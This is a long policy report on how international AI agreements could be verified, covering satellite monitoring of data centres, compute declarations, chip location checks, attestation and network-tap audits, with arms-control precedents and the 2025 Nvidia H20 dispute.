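Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, first published by Foreign Affairs, argues that the promise not to interfere with satellites helped "calm nerves and slow arms racing" over many decades. It adds that satellite data can help leaders resist domestic pressure for an unnecessary arms build-up. The end of the missile-gap scare is a good example, but it happened in 1961, before any treaty protected satellite monitoring.

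American planning did become steadier in the following years. The Space Review says President Johnson, under pressure over Soviet missile defences, sought better information about them. From 1966 the United States launched additional satellites and modified others to look for these defences, and by the end of the decade it could tell that the Soviet Union was not about to deploy an effective system. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, said in 1972 that confidence in such satellite-based estimates had allowed Nixon to enter the arms talks and sign the agreements. Evidence that the agreements then made planning steadier still is harder to find. After 1972 American officials continued to worry about a sudden Soviet build-up, and both countries went on adding warheads to their missiles.

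There is less evidence on whether protected monitoring improved crisis management. Overhead photographs were central to the Cuban missile crisis, but aircraft took them ten years before the agreements, and they were not the only source. Baker (2003), in *Tolerance of International Espionage*, notes that eight CIA reports of missile parts arriving in Cuban ports came before the flights. An informant in the Soviet military had also supplied drawings of similar sites, which helped confirm what the pictures showed. Satellites that dropped film were often too slow for a crisis. KENNEN, which sent its pictures down almost at once, did not fly until 1976, so any later improvement in crisis management may have come more from faster satellites than from the treaty clauses.

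It is also unclear whether the agreements reduced alarm when one side caught the other spying. When the National Security Agency found the bugged typewriters in 1984, the officials it briefed reacted with anything from astonishment to anger. The story became public in March 1985, but less than three years later the two governments signed the INF Treaty. The loss of the U-2 in 1960, however, had caused an international uproar. The agreements might explain part of the difference, but so might the kind of spying. A typewriter bug could only copy what embassy staff typed, while an aircraft deep inside Soviet airspace might have been carrying a bomb. An intrusion into an AI company's network is more like the aircraft, because it could also be an attack.

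Governments also had customs, independent of arms control, for dealing with spies. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a country expel a diplomat without giving a reason, and the other country often expels someone in return. In an example Chesterman gives, the United States ordered 50 Russians to leave in March 2001 after discovering that the FBI agent Robert Hanssen had been spying for Moscow, and Russia expelled 50 Americans in response. Such exchanges let a government show its anger and give both sides a familiar point at which to stop retaliating.

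### Is espionage part of the bargain?

Baker's explanation of why states tolerate espionage gives reason to doubt that a treaty would reduce it. He argues that spying helps states cooperate. Inspections usually follow a schedule, so a cheat can prepare for them. Satellites cannot see inside buildings or reveal what leaders intend, and a country may know when a satellite will pass overhead, as India did when it hid its preparations for a nuclear test. Baker thinks few governments would risk a security agreement if they could not also check on their partners secretly. When spies confirm that a partner has told the truth, trust increases and further agreements become easier.

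On this account, lawful monitoring and espionage work together, and a new agreement might give states more reason to spy because they would have more promises to check. This is plausible for spying that tests compliance. It is a much weaker explanation for spying like Tolkachev's, whose radar designs helped the United States prepare to fight Soviet aircraft. Baker also thinks that espionage can help negotiations by revealing what the other side wants. The typewriter bugs may have done this for Soviet negotiators, but the Americans had little reason to think the bugs helped cooperation.

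Chesterman describes arms control as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side may cheat because it fears the other will, even though both would do better by cooperating. Information about the other side's conduct can reduce that fear. He notes that some arms-control treaties, unusually, forbid counterintelligence that interferes with verification. In the 1972 agreements, that rule did not protect secret agents. The Soviet Union could arrest Tolkachev and remove the cable tap without breaking the rule.

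Lawyers disagree about the legal status of espionage outside such agreements. *Pragmatism and Principle* cites a review that sorts scholars by whether they consider it illegal, "not illegal" or neither. Terry (2020) argues that peacetime espionage is usually clearly unlawful, whether a state uses agents or hackers. Steven Ratner, a law professor at the University of Michigan, says that international law explicitly allows some spying, such as checking that states obey treaties, and does not ban routine espionage, according to Michigan Law.

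Ratner's example needs qualifying because arms-control treaties authorise states to check compliance with their own technical means but, as Baker acknowledges, none specifically makes espionage legitimate. Chesterman also cites a basic rule that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. An agent who enters a foreign laboratory without permission breaks that rule, unlike a satellite in orbit. A treaty that protects agreed sensors would therefore not by itself make other forms of spying more acceptable.

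### Better satellites or better rules?

Satellites were improving quickly both before and after 1972, so the United States would probably have used them for more of its intelligence work even without the agreements. The clauses could still have reduced spying indirectly by helping to keep the satellites safe. If the Soviet Union had started blinding American satellites in the 1970s, the United States would have needed another way to count missile silos, and might have used more agents or more flights near the Soviet border.

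That possibility is difficult to test. Neither country attacked the other's satellites before or after 1972, so historians cannot compare spying when satellites were under attack with spying when they were safe. The known spying operations are also a poor sample, since many became public only because someone betrayed them or the other side found them. The most useful evidence would be records of missions that a government cancelled because a protected satellite had already collected the information. In 1974 Scoville speculated that such decisions might explain reported cutbacks in the American intelligence agencies, but he found it hard to believe that the agencies could not do more.

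## What can outside observation and compute declarations show?

Data centres are the easiest part of AI development for a rival to watch from outside. The largest take a year or two to build, use as much electricity as a city and turn nearly all of it into heat. Private researchers already monitor them with satellite pictures that anyone can buy. The public can therefore judge how well this kind of monitoring works, which nobody outside government could do for missile silos in 1972.

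### Fans, generators and power lines

The most detailed public record comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its *Methodology* explains that three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most informative, because a building's capacity to remove heat limits how much computing equipment it can run.

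Epoch AI counts a data centre's cooling units, measures their fans and compares them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. From this it estimates IT power, the electricity available to the servers and network equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 percent of the time.

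The method also works on Chinese sites without China's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land. In March 2026, water vapour over the cooling towers suggested that one building was running. A second building had no vapour and still had a crane above it. By May, its turning fans had left coloured smears in the image and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI counted it as operational. Epoch AI estimates that the campus now has 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit for comparing chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, this is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This estimate would be useful to an American official who feared a sudden Chinese surge, although it covers only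 one campus.

Satellite images show the progress of construction better than they show how a finished building is used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

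Power lines and heat provide further evidence. The commentary on the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* discusses how to find hidden chips. It notes that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite pictures, and that satellites could also detect the work of burying them. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat in patches as small as 3.5 metres across. That may be sharp enough to show which parts of a site are running, though the Federation of American Scientists treats this as a subject for future research.

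### How small a data centre can outsiders find?

The table compares two assessments of how detection depends on size. The training times are from the draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and are calculated for chips running at half their maximum speed. The descriptions of cooling equipment are from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | What shows outside | Draft treaty (2025) | Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), if nobody hides the site |
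|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 3 hours | A very large site with its own substation | Easy to find | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | Probably fairly easy | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Unclear | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Quite difficult below this size | No distinguishing sign |

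In both assessments, detection becomes doubtful somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the evidence for that figure is thin. The figure in the draft treaty is an informed judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on one image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

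Finding a data centre somewhere in a large country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from public pictures alone, because the buildings can look too ordinary. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or its work on a neighbouring site, and then looks for it in pictures. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. An intelligence agency should do better, since it has more satellites and can intercept communications, but nobody outside government knows how much better.

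These estimates are less reassuring if a state is trying to hide its chips. It could build underground, generate its own electricity or use a building disguised as an aluminium smelter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that even inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site with strong security. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) argue in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that hiding chips under the sea is less promising, because satellites could observe the shipyards and cable-laying ships, and large training runs need constant repairs by hand.

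### Following the chips

Another approach is to count chips as they leave the factory and trace where they went. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or their components, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, each of which might be too small to attract attention.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. This limits the size of any hidden cluster, but a million chips would be enough for several of the largest sites in the table. The total is an estimate. Companies often do not publish exact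 sales, so Epoch AI worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Tracking chips requires sales records, customs data and informants, which a treaty clause that protects satellites would not cover. It also works better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, because the United States can ask Nvidia, but not Huawei, how many it sold and to whom. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The draft treaty's commentary estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

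### What stays inside the building

Pictures can show that a data centre is running, but not what it is computing. An outside observer cannot tell which model a company is training, what method it is using or how well the model performs. The observer may not even know whose model it is, since AI companies rent computing capacity from other firms and often keep the details secret. This gap is larger than the one satellites left in the 1970s. A missile silo had one purpose, even if satellites could not see the warheads inside, whereas the same data centre can be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next.

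A power meter at the site could distinguish training from answering users' requests. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering requests produces no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that took at least two readings a second. The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It has not been tested on a real data centre, where other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms. The watched state would have to let someone install the meter, so this would be a form of access to the facility.

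### How a declaration turns a sighting into a test

If a government has promised to declare every data centre above a certain size, a satellite picture of an undeclared one can reveal a violation. Without an agreement, the picture shows only that the data centre exists. The INF Treaty's declarations likewise made it possible for photographs of SS-20 missiles to reveal violations. Under START I, the two sides also exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms in confidence.

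A dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how outside observation could work for data centres. The AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site. In the spring of 2025, campaigners commissioned a flight that photographed 35. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. By October, when its permit allowed 15 permanent turbines, a satellite picture showed 12. Because the turbines were outdoors, the campaigners could compare their number with the official one without knowing what they were powering.

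The draft treaty would require much more. Within 120 days, each state would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and how they are connected. The state would update it at least every 90 days and announce chip transfers two weeks ahead. Before any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the state would report the run's expected total FLOP and give inspectors supervised access to the code and data.

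Outsiders could check some of these declarations much better than others. A satellite can confirm that a declared site exists and that its cooling roughly fits its declared power. Sales records can support a claim about who owns the chips. Outsiders can only infer the number and type of chips from power, cooling and records, and they cannot check a report about a training run. Any false declaration would still carry some risk, because it would have to agree with everything the other side might learn from a sales ledger, a defector or a later inspection.

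### A worked example

Building 6 at the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia is under construction and due to open in early 2028. It can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950 series chips. Racks in the area are about 76 percent full, so Epoch AI assumes the building will contain 76,000 chips. Suppose China declared exactly that number.

Epoch AI expects the building to add 135 MW of IT power to the campus, or about 1,780 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and network. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40 percent, which would bring the building's total capacity to between 162 and 189 MW. Its average power use would be lower, since Epoch AI finds that data centres usually draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

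The projected computing capacity is equal to that of 37,000 H100s, or about 7.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the most the building could do in a year is:

7.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

In practice it might run at half that speed, which would still take it past the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under eight hours and to 10<sup>26</sup> in about a month.

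Now suppose that American analysts study the finished building's cooling towers and estimate 200 MW of IT power instead of 135. The difference is larger than the factor of 1.4 that covers most of Epoch AI's errors, but it has several possible explanations:

- The analysts may be wrong. One estimate in five falls outside that range, and they may have misidentified the coolers.
- The cooling may be spare. A full building of 100,000 chips would need about 178 MW, and engineers normally add a margin.
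- Some of the power may go to ordinary servers that have nothing to do with AI.
- China may have installed more chips than it declared. At 1,780 watts each, 200 MW would run about 112,000.

Later pictures could show whether all the fans were turning, but they probably would not settle the question alone. The United States could also ask China for an explanation, as it and the Soviet Union asked each other in the Standing Consultative Commission.

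A declaration could match the estimate and still be false. If Huawei filled the empty racks with 24,000 undeclared chips, the building would need 178 MW, which is still within a factor of 1.4 of the declared figure. Running at half speed, the extra chips could perform about 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year.

China could also declare its power use accurately but misreport its chips. Teague and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 MW, so 135 MW could run about 90,000 smuggled H100s, with more than twice the declared computing capacity. Computing capacity per megawatt also rises as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the campus's IT power will increase by two-thirds by 2028, and its computing capacity will increase four and a half times.

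Declarations are much more useful for finding an undeclared site than for checking the contents of a declared one. To count the chips, someone would have to look inside the building, or the chips would need a built-in reporting mechanism.

### What the law already makes companies report

The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training. The company must also keep records of the compute and energy that went into the model and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act covers models that companies offer in the EU and exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

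California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They must publish a report when they release such a model and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest companies must also publish their safety plans and send that office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law does not require companies to disclose where their data centres are or how many chips those centres contain.

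China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers whose public services can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, but these filings are not compute declarations.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer. It required companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the model's weights and how it did in safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or roughly 50,000 H100s, also had to report its location and total computing power. Building 6 alone would have fallen just below that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still urging Congress to require transparency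 by law about the risks of automated AI research. It also wanted American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without the other side's cooperation.

None of these rules gives a foreign rival access to companies' confidential reports. A Chinese official can read what a company publishes under SB 53, but not its reports to the Office of Emergency Services. To serve as declarations between rivals, the reports would have to go to the other government and cover sites and chips as well as models. They would also have to include government and military data centres, which would house the projects a rival feared most.

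The United States and China could start with less than the full register. The draft treaty's drafters sketch one path in which the two countries would confidentially disclose information about their most important AI systems once a year. The disclosures would include each system's purpose, the hardware it ran on, and the locations and capacities of the data centres, but not weights or algorithms. Each country would also announce its largest training runs in advance. The other country could use satellites to check the locations and, roughly, the capacities, but it would have to take most of the rest on trust.

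### Does compute still measure what matters?

Critics of compute limits object that compute is becoming a poorer measure of what a model can do. Training methods keep improving, so a given ability takes less compute each year. If better methods let a developer do with 1,000 chips what used to take 10,000, the work moves from a building that satellites would probably find to one that looks like a hospital. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail well before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones.

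One response is to lower the limits as training methods improve. The draft treaty's drafters chose 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP partly to leave room for progress, and the limit is already below the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. But lower limits would require monitoring smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find. The drafters would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that a state is complying with such restrictions, and weighs their effect on privacy, among other things. The draft treaty relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance, and a rival would find these far more intrusive than a satellite.

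How serious the objection is depends on what a government wants to know. If it fears a particular dangerous ability, compute becomes a worse guide as that ability takes less compute to achieve. If it mainly wants to know whether its rival is pulling ahead, compute remains more useful, because the leading developers have combined efficient methods with larger data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A state with no large sites is unlikely to be far ahead unless it has made a secret breakthrough, which satellites would not detect.

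A second objection is that a limit on initial training does not cover the great deal of compute developers now use afterwards. They train the model further on particular skills, and they let the finished model work longer on each problem or run many copies at once. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover these later stages, and the draft treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

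Counting chips answers this objection better than counting training runs, because the same chips do all of this work. The yearly maximum of 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for Building 6 applies whether Huawei uses the building to train models or to run them. Counting chips would also help with training spread over several sites, if states declared their small clusters as well as their large ones. But a total for all uses is little help in judging how worrying any one of them is. The same capacity could be used to answer customers' questions or to run thousands of copies of a model that is designing its successor.

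The Interim Agreement froze launchers but not warheads, and compute declarations could have a similar gap. Two states could declare every chip truthfully while their models became far more capable on the same hardware.

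## Could on-chip mechanisms serve as agreed sensors?

Functions built into AI chips might help show how many chips a data centre contains and what they are computing, which satellites cannot show. Some already exist, because companies that own thousands of expensive chips want to know where they are and whether anyone has tampered with them. Using them between rival states is much harder, because the monitored state controls the building and its rival may have made the chips.

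### Checking where a chip is

A location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The chip could not have prepared its answer in advance, because it did not know the number.
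4. The server multiplies half the delay by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, and the signal went by fibre, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a cautious verifier would set the limit at 750 kilometres. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds even by radio, so the chip that signed this reply cannot be in Beijing.

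The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables bend, network equipment causes delays and the chip needs time to sign. An operator can delay a reply to make a nearby chip seem distant, but cannot make a distant chip's reply arrive sooner. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy.

Using several servers can narrow the area further. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not to distinguish between two neighbouring data centres.

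Under an agreement on declared compute, the United States would need a server it trusted on Chinese soil, within a few dozen kilometres of the Huawei building in Inner Mongolia, to confirm a declaration of 76,000 chips there. If each chip had its own key, 76,000 different signatures would show that at least that many keys were nearby. Undeclared chips would not respond, so the check could confirm the declaration but could not show that it was complete.

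The method also fails if someone can copy a chip's key. A state could then put the key in a cheap device near the server and run the chip somewhere else. Voltgrid News reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Even an accurate location report does not show who is using a rented chip.

### Checking what a chip is and what it ran

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for it. When the chip starts up, it records a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. It changes if anyone alters the data, and it does not reveal the original. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

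The answer shows that a genuine chip of a certain type has loaded certain software, but not what the software then did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore considers chips that also log traces of their activities for confidential analysis. Such features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error of any method. However, they also pose severe security problems, and states might have to replace existing chips that are not secure enough.

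Attestation requires the verifier to trust the manufacturer. A company that controls the certificates could issue one for a chip that reports falsely, and its government might order it to. To rely on signatures from Huawei chips, American officials would have to trust Huawei, just as Chinese officials would have to trust Nvidia. Chinese officials may also worry that a chip made in a rival country is sending out more information than it should.

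### Checking what a data centre has computed

One way to avoid trusting the AI chips is to record the data that goes in and out of them. The most detailed plan for this is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It works as follows:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the data passing along a cable, sits on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside. It converts the traffic into hashes and sends only the hashes to the verifying state.
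2. The operator keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of what each part was. Because the verifier has the hashes, the operator can no longer change these records unnoticed.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds that data into a sealed enclosure inside its own data centre.
5. Computers in the enclosure check the data against the hashes and repeat the original calculation. They then check whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the chips were running an approved model.
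6. Only a verdict leaves the enclosure. If nothing is wrong, it may be no more than a list of the hashes examined.

The enclosure can check a small sample because a cheat does not know which records the verifier will choose. Suppose 1 percent of the records contain a violation. A randomly chosen record then has a 0.99 chance of being clean, and the chance that 300 of them are all clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times. The probability of catching at least one violation is:

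1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.951

The number of checks needed depends on the violation rate and hardly at all on the total number of records, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million. If only 0.1 percent of the records contain a violation, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to reach 95 percent.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

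- **The records are complete.** Sampling cannot find work that bypassed the taps or ran at a secret site.
- **The choice is random.** The operator must commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick.
- **Every check finds a violation if there is one.** If the checks missed half of them, 300 samples would catch a 1 percent violation rate with a probability of only 78 percent.
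- **Violations make up a meaningful share of the records.** If an operator handled a million requests and used 100 of them to design a weapon, 300 checks would have a 3 percent chance of finding one.

Repeated audits make cheating harder to hide. A state that cheats in 0.1 percent of its records would escape one audit of 300 samples about three times in four, but would escape ten such audits only 5 percent of the time. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, and so would stop if the expected harm from discovery exceeded the expected gain. This assumption is weaker for a state that expects cheating to bring a decisive lead, since it may accept a high risk of discovery.

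Repeating an AI calculation exactly is also difficult. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. If the verifier ignored small differences, an operator might hide information in them. Cankaya proposes that operators record whatever determines the order, including the type of chip, the software versions, how they divided the model among chips and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has used this approach to reproduce results exactly for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the program was not built for speed.

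### Sensors outside the chip

Network taps may be ready sooner than new security features in AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that some taps could be added to existing chips, as could sensors that measure power use. Built-in features would require redesigning the leading chips, and the new chips would then take years to replace the old ones. Taps also work even if the chip's manufacturer is dishonest, as long as no traffic can bypass them.

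Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to develop processors that two rival states would both trust. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build shared electronics for inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. One reason is that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, without adding parts or altering the layout. Such a change is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

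A network tap works like the factory gate at Votkinsk, and someone has to watch the perimeter as well. The verifying state would need to check that nobody had laid an extra cable, and to monitor who entered the data centre and what equipment they touched. It would also need sensors to detect radio or sound signals from the servers, which an operator might use to send data around the taps. Data could also leave through the power lines.

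Cankaya thinks keeping such hidden traffic below a few kilobits a second is more realistic than eliminating it. At one kilobit a second, copying a one-terabyte file would take more than 250 years, so nobody could move a large model that way. But that rate is also about 125 characters of text a second, enough for a model to answer questions in secret.

Training is harder to monitor than answering users' requests. A group of a few hundred chips can answer requests on its own, so only its links to the outside need taps. A large training run connects many more chips, so the monitored group might have to be the whole cluster. Otherwise the taps would have to go on the much faster links between parts of the cluster, where engineers do not yet know whether simple taps will work reliably. This is a serious gap because most proposed limits apply to training.

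### What exists and what it might cost

The most widely used system for reporting on AI chips is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 and made generally available for free in May 2026 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). It estimates a chip's location from data about the server and from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use the system. Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026), which is a small share of the world's AI chips.

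Fleet Intelligence is a commercial product for cooperative customers and is much less secure than an agreement between rivals would require. Nvidia supports signed attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and has not said when the new requirement will take effect.

The table shows how developed the main components are. The first row draws on Martin, the last on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and the others on Cankaya.

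| Component | Stage | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Location and identity reports | In commercial use | Fleet Intelligence, on more than 100,000 chips |
| Ordinary network taps | In commercial use | The Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices to copy and time its traffic |
| Filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic | Prototype | Researchers at Rice University built one on a programmable switch, but a treaty would probably need a hardwired version |
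| Exact repetition of AI calculations | Prototype | Works for a small model, but slowly |
| Test that a server's memory contains nothing hidden | Early experiments | The engineering firm Amodo Design has run initial tests |
| Taps that send only hashes, with rival processors checking them | Design | A published architecture that still needs engineering tests |
| Sealed enclosure with computers from each side | Design | Each building block has precedents, but the whole system does not |
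| Security features in AI chips that rivals could trust | Research goal | Simpler versions are common, but suppliers and tampering remain problems |

The available cost figures for a complete system are targets. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The goal is to install it within weeks or months, using parts that companies already sell. These targets are reasonable, but the draft also leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

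Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, might eventually make the enclosure unnecessary. One system needed 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). At that rate, 300 proofs would take about 67 hours. Larger models would take longer, and researchers have not worked out how to reproduce the original calculation's rounding inside such a proof.

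*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concluded in 2025 that states could probably evade both on-chip and off-chip methods until research and infrastructure advanced substantially. It called for trial programmes and for friendly experts to attack the systems to find weaknesses. Taps are closer to use than trusted AI chips, but no state could yet rely on either to catch a determined rival.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

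On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less advanced AI chip that Nvidia sold in China. The Trump administration had recently reversed an effective ban on the sales. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) noted that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions.

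In its statement, translated in heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the regulator also said that American AI experts had revealed that the technology for "remote shutdown" of Nvidia's chips was mature. It treated an American proposal and claims about what was technically possible as reasons for suspicion, without describing a particular flaw in the H20.

Nvidia replied in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips did not and should not contain any of these. The company cited the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government read them. Researchers found basic flaws in the system, and the government's access undermined users' confidence in it. Nvidia argued that any built-in way to disable a chip would likewise create a weakness that hackers could exploit.

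In August, after the reply, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, particularly for government or national security work. Beijing may have been sincerely worried, or it may have wanted more customers for Chinese chips. Nvidia's denial could not settle whether the H20 had hidden functions, because nobody can reliably prove that a complex chip has none.

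The Soviet Union could object that American satellites were spying, but the satellites stayed outside its missile bases. A Chinese company that buys a chip with an American reporting function puts the sensor inside its own data centre and runs valuable work on it. If the chip also has a hidden function, it may be able to copy or disrupt that work, as a network intruder could.

An agreed sensor would at least be public. In its blog post, Nvidia objected to secret access and to controls that users could not switch off, but it supported software that monitors chips with the user's knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence began as software of that kind. Some foreign companies will now have to use it, so their consent means less, but they will still know it is there.

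### American chip-security legislation

The American proposal was the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether exported AI chips had been diverted to forbidden destinations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department up to one year to impose the requirement. That version defines "chip security mechanism" to include periodic audits at the customer's site as well as software, firmware and hardware, so the act could become law without leading to any new on-chip mechanism.

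The industry has disagreed about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the required measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence announcement later that month supports his account, at least for identifying the country a chip is in.

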